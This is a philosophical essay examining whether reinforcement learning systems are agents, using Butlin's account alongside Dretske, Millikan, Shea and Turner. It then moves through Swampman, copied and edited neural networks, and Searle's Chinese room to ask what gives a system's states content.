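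Now suppose that the system could have grabbed a coin worth 4 points instead, but has no time for both. Before the update it would have taken the coin, because 4 is more than 2. Afterwards it takes the key. If it keeps finding the treasure, the key's value rises to 7.25, then to about 8.1, and approaches 9. A ladder that leads to the key will gain value in turn, so credit for the treasure gradually travels back through the moves that led to it. (DQN doesn't keep a separate number for each move. Its network calculates the values, and each correction to the weights also changes the estimates for similar situations.)

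The formula's middle term accounts for what the system can score later. If γ were 0, the error would be 0 − 2 = −2, the key's value would fall to 1, and the system would learn to take whatever scored immediately. With γ at 0.9, it learns to take the key because of what it can do with it afterward. Butlin calls such behavior *instrumental*. AlexNet could not learn it even if its labels did affect later images, because its training compares each output only with the correct label for the current image.

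Butlin concludes that an agent must meet two conditions. First, as Dretske required, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs because of a process that includes learning. Second, this process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning it uses information about how outputs lead from one input to the next and works to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game.

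The system does not need to represent where its actions lead. A system using Monte Carlo control plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each choice. If it picked up the key in four games and then scored 10, 10, 0 and 10, it values picking up the key at 7.5. The door is not part of the calculation. Butlin still counts such a system as an agent, because the consequences of picking up the key affected the totals and therefore what the system learned to do.

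### Cases that test the account

A *planner* is a program that receives a complete model of its environment from a programmer and calculates the best course of action. It looks many steps ahead, which DQN does not. Butlin still denies that it is an agent, because it has learned nothing and has little independence from its programmer. He does count an algorithm called R-Max as an agent. R-Max also plans, but it builds its own model by exploring, recording where each action leads and how rewarding each state is.

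This is a surprising place to draw the line, because the two programs could end up with identical models and make identical calculations. A chess program like the one Dennett discussed in 1971, with the rules and its methods built in, would presumably not be an agent either. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, follows Dennett and attributes goals to a system whenever doing so helps us predict, understand or control its behavior. On this view, a chess program can have the goal of capturing its opponent's queen, but a pocket calculator has no goals. However, Dung treats this as only a minimal form of one of five dimensions of agency, and agrees with Butlin that a built-in response to instrumental value does not add to a system's agency. Perhaps the planner is an agent in some respects and not in others. That seems better than denying that it is an agent at all, since it does choose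 its actions for their consequences.

In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a system repeatedly chooses among several levers that pay out at different average rates and has to learn which pays best. Butlin says systems for solving such problems are not generally agents, because pulling a lever does not change the situation the system faces next.

One could object that pulling a lever changes what the system knows. Suppose that lever A has given 5 points on average over a hundred pulls, while lever B gave 4 on its only pull. Trying B again will probably yield a point less than pulling A, but it might reveal that B usually gives 8, which would mean about 3,000 extra points over the next thousand pulls. Choosing B for that reason looks instrumental. Butlin could reply that in a typical bandit program an engineer wrote the rule for when to try uncertain levers, so the program did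 not learn to explore from the fact that exploring led to more reward later. A program that had learned to explore in that way, over many bandit problems, would be a harder case for him.

The bird that learned to eat red pellets closely resembles a bandit learner, because it saw one object at a time and pecking at one did not affect which came next. If birds are agents, this bird's behavior in the cage can't be the reason. On Butlin's account, the bird can still be an agent if its way of learning would also have assigned credit to earlier actions in a longer sequence, as psychologists who use reinforcement learning to explain animal behavior suppose.

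His third case is a *mimic*, a second network trained by supervised learning on a record of what DQN does in each state of a game, with the states as inputs and DQN's moves as the correct outputs. If the training goes well, it will play just like DQN. Butlin argues that the mimic is not an agent, because whether something is an agent depends on its history as well as on what it is now disposed to do. He is replying to people who conclude from this case that a system does not need reinforcement learning to be an agent.

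In one sense, the mimic does take the key because of the treasure, since without the treasure DQN would not have taken the key and the record would have been different. But the mimic's own learning was not sensitive to the treasure. If someone had altered the record to mark taking the coin as always the correct move, the mimic would have learned to take the coin and kept missing the treasure, whereas DQN would have discovered the treasure's value by playing.

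This shows that the two learning processes differ, but it is less clear that the finished systems do. If their weights happened to be identical, no test on either would reveal which was the agent, because that would depend entirely on how each system got its weights. Butlin accepts this, and also accepts that an exact copy of a person that came into being by chance would not be an agent at first.

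*Frozen* systems, whose weights no longer change, matter more in practice because many machines are eventually frozen. If agents are things that can learn to behave instrumentally, DQN is an agent before its first game, when it presses buttons at random, and stops being one when engineers end its training. Butlin prefers to say that agents are things that perform actions, and that an output is an action if the right kind of learning produced it. On this view, DQN becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of its behavior, and remains one after training ends.

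Butlin's verdict on frozen systems is more plausible than the alternative. A chess player who stopped learning at forty would still be trying to win at fifty. But the verdict fits a picture of learning that some researchers now question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists treating learning as finding the solution to a task among three assumptions that researchers should move away from. If adapting is what matters, a frozen system lacks something even if it still counts as an agent, since a frozen DQN would keep going to the old door after the treasure had been moved.

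### Functions of parts and goals of wholes

Butlin also explains why learning can give a system goals as well as functions. He accepts that parts of a network can get functions from learning, just as hearts get theirs from natural selection, since in both cases a part persists because of its effects.

Something can persist because of an effect without having that effect as its function. Suppose a hose leaks toxic gas, and the fumes overcome every repairer before the hole is sealed. The leak lasts because of its effect on the repairers, but harming them is not its function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in accepting that natural selection and learning from feedback create functions, partly because both produce complex systems that bring about their results reliably in varied conditions.

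AlexNet's panda pattern has a function in this sense because its effects during training explain why AlexNet has it. However, only the input image explains why AlexNet gave a particular output. With DQN, an explanation of why it took the key can include the treasure that taking the key tends to lead to. Butlin attributes the goal to DQN as a whole because the whole system, not any single part, makes the sequence of moves and receives the results.

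Butlin intends "has a goal" and "is an agent" to apply to exactly the same systems, so his claim that AlexNet has no goals can't independently support his claim that it isn't an agent. Someone who thinks that AlexNet's goal is to classify images correctly would reject both claims. Butlin suggests testing the account on biology, but leaves that for later work. The account should imply that most animals are agents and that most other organisms, populations and parts of organisms are not.

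CoinRun shows that Butlin's notion of a goal is unusual. The agents learned to run right because doing so led to the reward for the coin, so by his standard their goal was greater reward, and they failed at it when they ran past the coin. By Bennett's test, they were seeking the end of the level, and they succeeded. The first verdict is about the standard that the agents' training created, and the second is about the outcome that their behavior tends to produce. Butlin warns that his account isn't meant to describe what it is to have a goal in mind, so he need not choose between them. But the second is more useful for predicting what a trained machine will do.

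In 2023 Butlin and several co-authors used a similar idea of agency in a report on whether AI systems could be conscious. According to *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), they proposed that learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals is one indicator of consciousness, especially if the system responds flexibly to competing goals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets them as holding that reinforcement learning is enough for a basic form of agency, but with goals that come from outside the system. DQN's goals did come from outside, since programmers decided what scores points in each game. But a bird did not decide that pellets would taste good either, so if an outside source of rewards rules out real goals, it rules them out for birds too.

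### Does a machine act for reasons?

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes a stronger claim than in his 2022 paper on functions and goals. He argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. As Dung reports the argument, such a system represents facts that count in favor of an action, given its goals, and acts on them.

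In the game with the key, a model lets a system adapt faster when the treasure disappears. Suppose both systems have learned to value the key at 9 and the treasure at 10, and then someone empties the treasure room. A system with a model makes one wasted trip, records that the room is now worth nothing, and takes the 4-point coin in the next game. DQN's method stores values for taking the key and opening the door, but no record that the key leads to the room. With a learning rate of 0.5, the door's value falls to 5 after the first wasted trip, but the key's value is still 9. The key's value drops below the coin's only after four wasted trips.

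Psychologists call the first kind of control goal-directed and the second habitual. Dung accepts the distinction but denies that goal-directed control amounts to acting for reasons. The human brain also calculates the likely results of movements, through processes that nobody can experience or reflect on, and Dung does not want every such calculation to count as a reason. Dung requires the reasons to belong to the system itself, and proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs, can consider its reasons as reasons, and can endorse or revise them as a result.

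Dung offers this as sufficient for acting for reasons, but leaves open whether reasons can be a system's own in less demanding ways. So the proposal does not refute Butlin, but it does show that "reason" can mean either a fact that a system uses in choosing or a consideration that it can examine. The system with a model uses facts in choosing, but being able to search ahead does not guarantee that it can examine considerations. Dung is unsure whether even intelligent animals can do that.

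### Looking inside instead

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. This appears to reverse two of Butlin's verdicts. The planner that never learned compares the results of possible actions, so it would seem to be an agent. DQN stores only how good each action is, so it would seem not to be one, unless its network has learned to predict outcomes without anyone intending it to.

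Butlin considers the idea that agency depends on what happens at the moment of choice. He objects that this idea has trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before producing an output. The objection only works for someone already sure that DQN is an agent. Someone unsure of this might instead conclude that DQN resembles AlexNet more than the researchers' vocabulary suggests.

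The AI researcher Alex Turner suspects that people associate reinforcement learning with goals and planning largely because of the vocabulary. In the forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, he notes that researchers were calling the products of reinforcement learning "agents" by 1995, well before modern neural networks, and without having shown that this kind of training tends to produce planning or goals. He compares this to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal". He would rather call the trained system a *policy*, meaning a mapping from what it observes to the probability of each output, and call it "agentic" only if we find that it plans internally to achieve a goal it represents.

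Turner thinks that reinforcement learning can tie a network's existing abilities into the pursuit of goals, but that this has to be shown with evidence. One reader of the post argued that reinforcement learning leaves more room for goals to develop inside a system than supervised learning does, because it often gives only a distant reward that the system can't reach without instrumental behavior, while supervised learning corrects every output in detail.

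Butlin counts DQN's moves as actions because of the process that produced them, whether or not the network plans. Turner's question, which is about what develops inside the network, is more useful for predicting how a system will behave in a new setting. For example, if the easiest way to copy DQN's moves were to work out where each one would lead, the mimic might have learned to plan, and we could then call it agentic in Turner's sense. Butlin would still say that it was not an agent, even though it would choose its moves by considering their results.

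There may also be no single correct answer about where the system begins and ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that we can only say whether something is an agent relative to a frame of reference. This could matter for the mimic. The mimic alone learned by copying, but a larger system that includes DQN, the record and the mimic did learn from the consequences of moves. If that larger system counts as one thing, it meets Butlin's conditions, and the mimic is the part of it that now plays the game. Butlin would need a reason to draw the boundary around the mimic alone, and its being a separate file on a computer seems like a weak one.

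### Agency without content, or content without agency?

Butlin writes that his paper is "not concerned with representations", and his argument is compatible with most of Dretske's theory of content. AlexNet's panda pattern still gained control of an output because of what it correlated with, and it can misrepresent, as when a person in a panda costume activates it. The natural conclusion is that AlexNet has states with learned content but isn't an agent.

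Dretske himself could not easily accept this, because he used the same conditions to explain content and action. He also thought of a belief as a map by which we steer, and AlexNet does not steer anything. If Butlin is right about agency, the panda pattern could be about pandas in its own right without being a belief, much as the frog's signal could be about flies without the frog believing anything.

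The mimic supports this separation. Both it and DQN would probably have some state that responds to the key on the screen, and training would have kept that state because it improved the results. For DQN, that meant a higher score, and for the mimic, closer agreement with DQN's moves. In both networks the state was useful because it correlated with the key, so it would be odd if it were about the key in one and about nothing in the other.

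DQN has estimates of value, which AlexNet lacks and the mimic doesn't need. Its estimate of 2 for the key was too low, and it detected the error by comparing that estimate with the value it gave to opening the door. Wu requires that a representation's errors be failures within the system, not just to an observer. This seems easier to satisfy here than with AlexNet, whose errors depend on somebody else's labels. The comparison can still make an estimate worse. If the treasure room had been empty and the 10 was itself a mistake, raising the key's value to 5.5 would have increased the error. Only the reward provides information from outside the system, and it may take several games to correct the estimates.

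These estimates might represent something as good, and not only as likely to lead to points. In slides for the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what features a state needs to represent things as good or bad. A high value could be only a prediction that reward will follow, and predicting something doesn't represent it as good. But a high enough value also makes DQN act, for example by taking the key, which a mere prediction such as a weather forecast doesn't do.

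## Can a system have content without the right history?

Suppose a second bird came together by chance a moment ago, with a brain exactly like that of the bird that learned to eat red pellets. Small red things turn on a state R in both birds, and R makes both of them peck. According to Dretske's theory, R is about pellets only in the first bird, because only that bird learned to peck when R was on. Anyone who accepts this theory has to say that two systems that work in exactly the same way now can differ in whether their states are about anything, because their histories differ.

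Dretske has plenty of company. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) discusses *teleosemantics*, the family of theories on which content depends on functions, and counts him among the overwhelming majority of its defenders, who think that functions depend on history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually identify a thing's function with what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. But several kinds of history might matter, and some philosophers think that none does. It helps to separate four claims about what fixes a state's content:

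- **Evolutionary origin.** A state has content only if natural selection shaped the system that has it.
- **A designer's intention.** A state is about whatever its designer or user means it to be about. This is an assigned function, so the content is derived.
- **The individual's learning history.** A state is about something because of what happened while the system learned to use it.
- **Present organization.** Content depends only on how the system works now and what surrounds it now, so exact duplicates in the same surroundings share all their contents.

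Few philosophers hold any of these views in its pure form. Millikan, for instance, thinks that what a thought refers to depends on both evolution and learning.

### Davidson's Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

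Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes. It can't recognize his friends, because it has never met them, and it can't remember his house. When it says "house", it can't mean what Davidson meant, because it did not learn the sound in a setting that would give it that meaning, or any meaning. The story was his alternative to Putnam's Twin Earth, which Putnam had used to argue that what is in people's heads does not settle what they mean.

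Davidson qualifies this conclusion in a footnote. He says he is not suggesting that an object created artificially or by accident could not think. Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history that would make sense of the claim that it is remembering things or thinking about them. On this view, a robot that left the factory yesterday also lacks the necessary history but could acquire it over time. Davidson does not say how long that would take.

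Davidson claimed no originality for the Swampman example, and credited Stich with a very similar one. Millikan had also described an accidental double three years earlier and denied that it would have any beliefs, hopes or fears. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan explains that Davidson's reason was Swampman's lack of a personal past, while hers was mainly its lack of an evolutionary past.

### Is it only a question of words?

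Millikan first considers whether the dispute is only about words. She borrows a story from William James, in which campers walk around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps turning to face them. They have been north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never behind it. Going around something usually involves both circling it and passing behind it, so ordinary usage doesn't settle whether they have gone around the squirrel. Similarly, thoughts normally come with an evolutionary past, a personal past and a certain organization in the head. Swampman has only the last, so perhaps we can choose whether to call its states thoughts.

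Millikan thinks more is at stake because sciences study what she calls *real kinds*, groups whose members are alike for a good reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs get their genes by copying from earlier frogs, and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Swampman isn't like other people for any such reason. We can correctly expect it to salivate, but only because it matches Davidson and Davidson is human. We couldn't use what we know about people in general to infer anything about an object that had formed in a swamp by chance. Its organs don't have functions either. Millikan says that if its brain would make good soup, making soup is as much the brain's function as thinking. There is then no correct way for Swampman to use its brain, and she concludes that it doesn't think at all.

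According to Millikan, Neander agreed that Swampman is not human, on the grounds that biologists define species by descent and philosophers should not change the definition. Millikan replies, fairly, that this alone doesn't show that anything important depends on how biologists use the word.

Dretske's theory implies the same about a new Swampman, since it has not learned anything. He compared Swampman to a duplicate of his own car that comes into existence by chance. If the needle on the duplicate's dashboard does not move with the gas level, we can't say the gauge is broken, because the needle never had the job of showing that level.

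### Could dispositions do the work of a past?

Even without a past, Swampman is disposed to respond to certain things. It would smile if Davidson's wife came in, and it would bite into an apple if it were hungry. Perhaps its thoughts are about whatever it would respond to in the right way.

Millikan argues that dispositions can't pick out what a thought is about. Swampman's actual encounters are an unreliable guide, since it might mistake the wife's sister Elise for her in the garden and never find out. Adding possible encounters brings in far too many, including some where Swampman would fail to recognize the wife in a perfect disguise and others where it would greet a lookalike from Australia who had moved to Berkeley. Counting only what it would do in normal conditions doesn't help, because which conditions are normal for recognizing a particular person or a beech tree depends on training.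 Millikan can tell beeches from elms at some distance in reasonable light because her experience trained her to, and different training would have fitted someone else for different trees and conditions. Swampman has had no training, so no conditions are normal for it.

Suppose a neural network's panda pattern also turns on for photographs of people in panda costumes. We could try to find out what the pattern means by counting what turns it on in a large set of pictures, but the answer will depend on how many costumes are in the set. If the network learned from photographs of real pandas, we have a reason to treat its response to costumes as an error. If nobody trained it, it is hard to see why one set of pictures should matter more than another.

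Someone who ties content to a system's present organization can look at its internal structure as well as its responses. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses theories on which an internal structure represents something because it mirrors that thing, as the layout of a map mirrors a town. Since almost any structure mirrors something, defenders of these theories generally add that the system must use the match in a way that explains its success at some task. This addition is sensible, but it requires a standard of success, and it is not obvious what could set that standard for a system with no past and no designer.

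### How Swampman could start to think

In Shea's view, we say what an animal represents in order to explain why it succeeds or fails. For example, a rat gets back to its food because it represents the food's location correctly, and goes hungry if it represents the location wrongly. So a theory of content first has to say which outcomes are successes.

Shea calls an outcome of a system's behavior a *task function* if the system produces it *robustly*, in varied circumstances and despite disturbances, and if something in the past explains why the system produces it. Natural selection may have favored earlier systems that produced the outcome, feedback may have taught this system to produce it, or producing it may have helped this organism survive. Shea says that each of these processes *stabilizes* the outcome. He also allows deliberate design to supply task functions, but sets those aside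 when he explains where underived content comes from.

Shea imagines two monkeys created by lightning in a swamp. The first reaches for any grape it sees and gets it. The second reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. At first neither is making a mistake, because there is nothing either is supposed to do. But after a while the first monkey has eaten some grapes, which have strengthened its way of reaching and helped keep it alive. If a fault now makes it reach to the right, it has failed, and we can explain the failure by saying that it misrepresented where the grape was.

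*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports that Shea therefore accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content, but thinks its states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. Davidson's footnote takes a similar view, although he requires past contact with the things Swampman is to think about, while Shea requires a history of stabilized success. Millikan's position seems much stricter. If thinking requires organs that evolved for it, Swampman could live with Davidson's wife for forty years and still have no thoughts about her. That is hard to believe, and Shea's view avoids it while keeping a reason to deny that the two new monkeys differ in accuracy.

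### Does the example refute historical theories?

Many philosophers find even the milder verdict absurd. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who favor a naturalistic account of the mind, which found that Swampman was the main reason they had not adopted teleosemantics. Rosa Cao notes that historical accounts also fit awkwardly with scientific practice, because psychologists and neuroscientists posit representations freely.

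Dennett distrusts the Swampman example itself. In 1996 he asked whether something would be a shark if a cow gave birth to it and it matched a shark atom for atom. He thought a biologist would take the question for a labored joke. In nature, sharks have both shark parents and shark bodies, and biologists have never had to decide which of the two makes something a shark. Dennett saw no more reason to demand a verdict on Swampman. The intentional stance would predict its behavior well, and he doesn't think there is any deeper fact about its content.

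Other doubts concern the Swampman story itself. *Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that the story fails on its own terms, partly because Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. Millikan reports that biologists object that large molecules such as hemoglobin won't form just because the right parts collide, since cells have to build them through long sequences of reactions.

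An unrealistic case can still be informative. Biologists have learned a lot about how toads detect prey by showing them cardboard worms, which no toad meets in the wild. *Functions and mental representation* describes a more realistic version of Swampman, in which genetic engineering produces humanlike individuals who are not products of natural selection in the relevant sense. It concludes that representation had better not depend on natural selection. This is a good objection to the claim about evolutionary origin, because it would be strange to deny that such a person has thoughts at the age of thirty. By then, though, the person would have learned a great deal, so the case doesn't count against Dretske or Shea.

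### A copy, an edit and a coincidence

Two of the cases that philosophers had to imagine are ordinary events with neural networks. Engineers routinely copy trained networks to other machines and sometimes change a network's weights directly. Williams mentions methods that researchers describe as "editing" a model's representations. The third case, a network that matches a trained one by chance, is realistic only on a very small scale.

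With enough training, the toy fly detector's two weights come very close to 0.55 and 0.45. A computer that picks each weight at random from the hundred values 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 0.99 has a one in 10,000 chance of picking 0.55 and then 0.45. For a network with a million weights, the chance of a match at the same precision would be one in a number written as 1 followed by two million zeros. Such a match is still physically possible, since a computer can store any list of numbers.

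If someone generated thousands of random pairs and kept one because it detected flies, its weights would no longer be there merely by chance, because keeping it for what it does is a kind of selection, like the tinkerer's choice of a circuit board. A true chance network must match a trained one without anyone having chosen it for that match.

The three cases involve a larger network that learned to label photographs and has a panda pattern. In the first, an engineer copies its weights to a second machine. In the second, she changes some weights by hand in another copy so that raccoons turn on the panda pattern and pandas no longer do. In the third, a random process happens to produce a network with exactly the same weights as the original.

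| What fixes content | Copied network | Edited network | Chance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary origin | No content of its own | No content of its own | No content of its own |
| A designer's intention | Pandas, if that is still what the engineers use the pattern for | Raccoons, if that is what the editor wants it to mean | Nothing until someone gives it a use |
| The individual's learning history | Pandas, if a copy shares the history of its original | Still pandas, so it is wrong about raccoons | Nothing until it learns |
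| Present organization | Pandas, if that is what the original's pattern is about | Raccoons | The same as in the original |

The table's condition about copies matters because, strictly speaking, the second machine has never learned anything. Butlin applies his account of agency to particular implementations of an algorithm, not to the algorithm itself, so an implementation that was never trained may not count as having learned. If it doesn't, very few of the networks people use have learned content, since companies usually train a network once and then run it on many other machines.

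It seems better to say that the copy shares the original's history, because copying preserves the causal link to training. The copy has weights of 0.55 and 0.45 because training produced those weights in response to flies. If training had stopped after the toy detector's first correction, a copy would have received 0.27 and 0.17 instead. A random process that happened to pick 0.55 and 0.45 would have picked them no matter what the training had done. Dretske wanted to know why a state leads to a certain output, and the flies that changed the original's weights are part of the answer for the copy but not for the chance network.

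Millikan's account of frogs supports this. A frog resembles its parents because its genes are copies of theirs, so the resemblance is no accident, and neither is the resemblance between a network and its copy. But someone who accepts that the copy has content will find it harder to follow Dretske in denying that there are innate beliefs. The copied network starts with what another network learned, much as a cuckoo chick hatches with wiring that it owes to its ancestors' successes. This makes the parity argument look stronger. The imitated system's training also shapes the behavioral mimic, but only through that system's moves, because the mimic's weights come from its own training.

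The theories disagree most sharply about the edited network. Unlike Dennett's coin detector, which acquired a new function in Panama without changing internally, the network has changed internally but the pattern's history is the same. Training kept the pattern because it correlated with pandas, so on Dretske's theory it now misrepresents raccoons as pandas. On a theory of present organization, there is no mistake, because the pattern now represents raccoons.

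Suppose the engineer trains the network further with correct labels. Whenever a raccoon activates the pattern, training will weaken the pattern's link to the word "panda" and strengthen its link to "raccoon". Once the pattern controls that word because it occurs with raccoons, the learning account will also count it as being about raccoons. There may be no exact moment when its content changes. Before this retraining, the engineer could *intend* the pattern to mean "raccoon", but that would give it only an assigned function.

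Real edits will often be harder to classify than this one. Training still explains nearly everything a network does after an engineer adjusts one weight in a million, but it explains nothing if she works out and enters every weight herself, in which case the result is a designed machine. For edits between these extremes, we would have to ask how far training still explains what each state does.

Swampman can learn, so according to Shea it will soon have states with content. But if the chance network's weights are frozen, feedback can't change them, and the network won't acquire any content through its own learning, however long it labels photographs. People could still give it a use immediately.

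### If both duplicates are equally predictable

Suppose one laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Both test their subject's memory, scan his brain and build models of how he finds his way around. Defenders of the Swampman example expect both laboratories to do equally well. They infer that explanations involving representations don't depend on the subject's past. Similarly, someone who has found that the trained network labels 97 percent of a set of photographs correctly can predict that the chance network will score 97 percent on the same set.

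Defenders of a historical theory should concede all of this about prediction. Exact duplicates in the same surroundings will do the same things, and Millikan herself says that Davidson and Swampman briefly belong to one real kind, defined by their inner makeup. But predicting the same behavior from both doesn't establish that they have the same content. A shopkeeper who predicts that a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery will both pass is right both times, even though only the genuine one came from the mint.

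A network's past lets us call some of its outputs mistakes. Suppose that both networks label a person in a panda costume "panda", as the predictor foresaw. We can say that the trained network made a mistake, because training kept the pattern behind that label for responding to pandas, and here it responded to a costume. The chance network gave an answer its users didn't want, but nothing about the network itself makes that answer a mistake. Dretske would add that only in the trained network does a past with pandas explain why it is set up to give that label.

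The critic can reply that psychologists often identify errors without knowing how their subjects evolved. The Swampman laboratory would say that its subject misremembers his breakfast, because he never had one. This is true, but the researchers would be assuming that he has an ordinary human past. Similarly, shopkeepers accept banknotes without tracing them to the mint, which doesn't show that a note's origin is irrelevant to whether it is genuine.

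A harder reply is that laboratory work needs only as-if content. In the forum thread *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one writer is willing to ascribe meaning to the thoughts of a person without an evolutionary history because we can understand them as *optimized* to match the world, much as we understand a grandmaster's moves as attempts to win. Another writer answers that no process has optimized Swampman's thoughts, so this view is the intentional stance and gives up the idea that history constitutes content. The second writer is right about what the theory requires. But if as-if content works just as well in every experiment, the historical theorist has to show why a second, stricter notion is worth having. The best argument for the stricter notion is that it determines which responses are mistakes, but this matters little to someone who only wants to predict what the system will do next.

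If engineers have trained a network and not edited it since, the two sides can agree that the panda pattern is about pandas and differ only about why. The raccoon edit makes their disagreement more practical. An engineer who goes by the network's present workings will say that the pattern detects raccoons and that its link to the word "panda" is wrong, while one who goes by its training will say that the link is fine and that the pattern now misclassifies raccoons as pandas. Both would predict the same output for the next photograph, but they would repair different parts of the network.

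## Could a system learn and still mean nothing?

The two engineers who disagreed about the raccoon edit both assumed that the panda pattern was about something. Some philosophers think this was a mistake. In their view, however closely training ties a state to pandas, the state means nothing unless the system also has something that training does not supply. Searle thinks this is whatever lets brains produce minds, while others think it is conscious experience or a commitment to getting things right.

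### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, and the rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, and the question is whether he ate it. Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story mentions a hamburger. A computer that runs the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

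His target was "strong AI", the claim that the right program is enough for a mind. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gives the argument three premises:

1. Programs are formal, which means that they manipulate symbols without regard to what the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Form is not enough for content.

It follows that running a program is not by itself enough for a mind.

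The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do every step in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for "hamburger". *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) welcomes this version of the story, because the man would be doing what computers routinely do when they run an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Haugeland also thought that the man merely implements another mind, so his ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant. Cole adds that if someone asks in Chinese how tall the speaker is, or what he had for breakfast, the answers won't be Searle's.

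These replies show that Searle is too quick to conclude from the man's not understanding Chinese that nothing in the room understands it. They don't establish that something in the room does understand Chinese, because for that we would need to know what could give the symbols their meaning.

### Adding a camera

One suggestion is that if engineers put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, it could perhaps learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing and handling one. Searle replies by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are only more shapes.

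Fodor objected that Searle had only shown that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world. Another kind, he said, might work. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that if Searle went out and acted among Chinese speakers, he would soon realize what the symbols meant. That seems true, but Searle would be using a mind he already has, so his success wouldn't tell us whether a computer could do the same.

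Chalmers (1992) explains in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* why no version of this reply could satisfy Searle. Searle held that if he were a brain in a vat, he could have the same mental states he has now, although most of his beliefs would be false. Content of this kind depends only on what happens inside the system, so no connection to the outside can supply it. Dretske, Millikan and Davidson think that content depends partly on a thinker's relations to things outside. The Chinese room argument can't settle this dispute, because it counts against their view only if we already agree that the man would notice content from the inside.

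### What if the man revises the book?

In Searle's original Chinese room story, someone who understood Chinese presumably wrote the rules, a point that *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) emphasizes. This makes it more plausible that, as Searle claims, any meaning in a computer is really in the minds of its programmers and users. The same reasoning does not carry over to a rulebook shaped by feedback.

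Suppose the rules start out full of random numbers. After each answer, someone passes in a slip with a score, and the man uses it to change the numbers, following instructions on the last page of the book. He can do this without knowing what the numbers are for. He could have done the sums that trained the toy fly detector without learning that they had anything to do with flies. After enough slips, which might take many lifetimes, the answers are good.

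The man still knows no Chinese, so Searle's point about him still holds. But the person who wrote the book no longer needed to know any either. The people who score the answers still need to know Chinese, but we can remove them too. The room could instead control a robot that looks for places to recharge, with each slip recording the change in the robot's battery. Then nobody would have to know how any number in the book relates to charging points, yet some of the numbers would be there because they helped the robot find them.

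Dretske could accept the conclusion of Searle's argument without giving up his own theory. The chance network runs the same program as the trained network but has no content on Dretske's theory, so his theory also implies that running a program isn't enough. The trained network also has a history, and we can't infer from a premise about formal symbols whether a history can give them content. Searle would presumably reply that the slips are just more squiggles to the man in the room. That is true, but a state could be about charging points without the man or the robot knowing that it is. Dennett similarly thought Searle had confused the claim that a program can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce *consciousness* of meaning.

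By 1990, supporters of neural networks were saying that the Chinese room argument applied only to older programs, which followed explicit rules for handling symbols. Searle answered with the Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who do the work of the units and connections in a network. With suitable adjustments they could answer Chinese questions correctly, but nobody in the gym would know a word of Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn one. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland calls this argument fallacious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that even if nobody in the hall understands Chinese, it doesn't follow that the simulation as a whole doesn't.

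Searle was right that if one man can't produce understanding by calculating, a crowd can't do it merely by dividing up the work, since one person can do step by step any calculation that many people can do at once. Chalmers finds a more important difference between older programs and networks in where the meaning is supposed to be. In the older programs, a single symbol such as ELEPHANT was meant to stand for elephants, and the program operated directly on that symbol. In a network, a pattern across many units does the representing, and the individual units need not stand for anything. We should therefore expect the man to find each number meaningless when he looks at it alone, even if the whole pattern has content. Chalmers concludes that networks are less vulnerable to Searle's argument. That seems right, but it only removes an obstacle to thinking that a network's patterns have meaning.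 Our reason to think that a pattern is about elephants in particular comes from the training, not from the number of units.

### The powers of the brain

Searle thought that thinking depends on the brain's *causal powers*, meaning its ability to produce mental states through its particular biology, and that an artifact with equivalent powers could think. Martians might have such powers despite being made of different material. He compared the question of whether other materials could have them to asking whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll, and in 1990 he considered it "up for grabs" whether people could build a thinking machine. But he held that simulating the brain would not be enough, just as a computer simulation of a stomach cannot digest a pizza.

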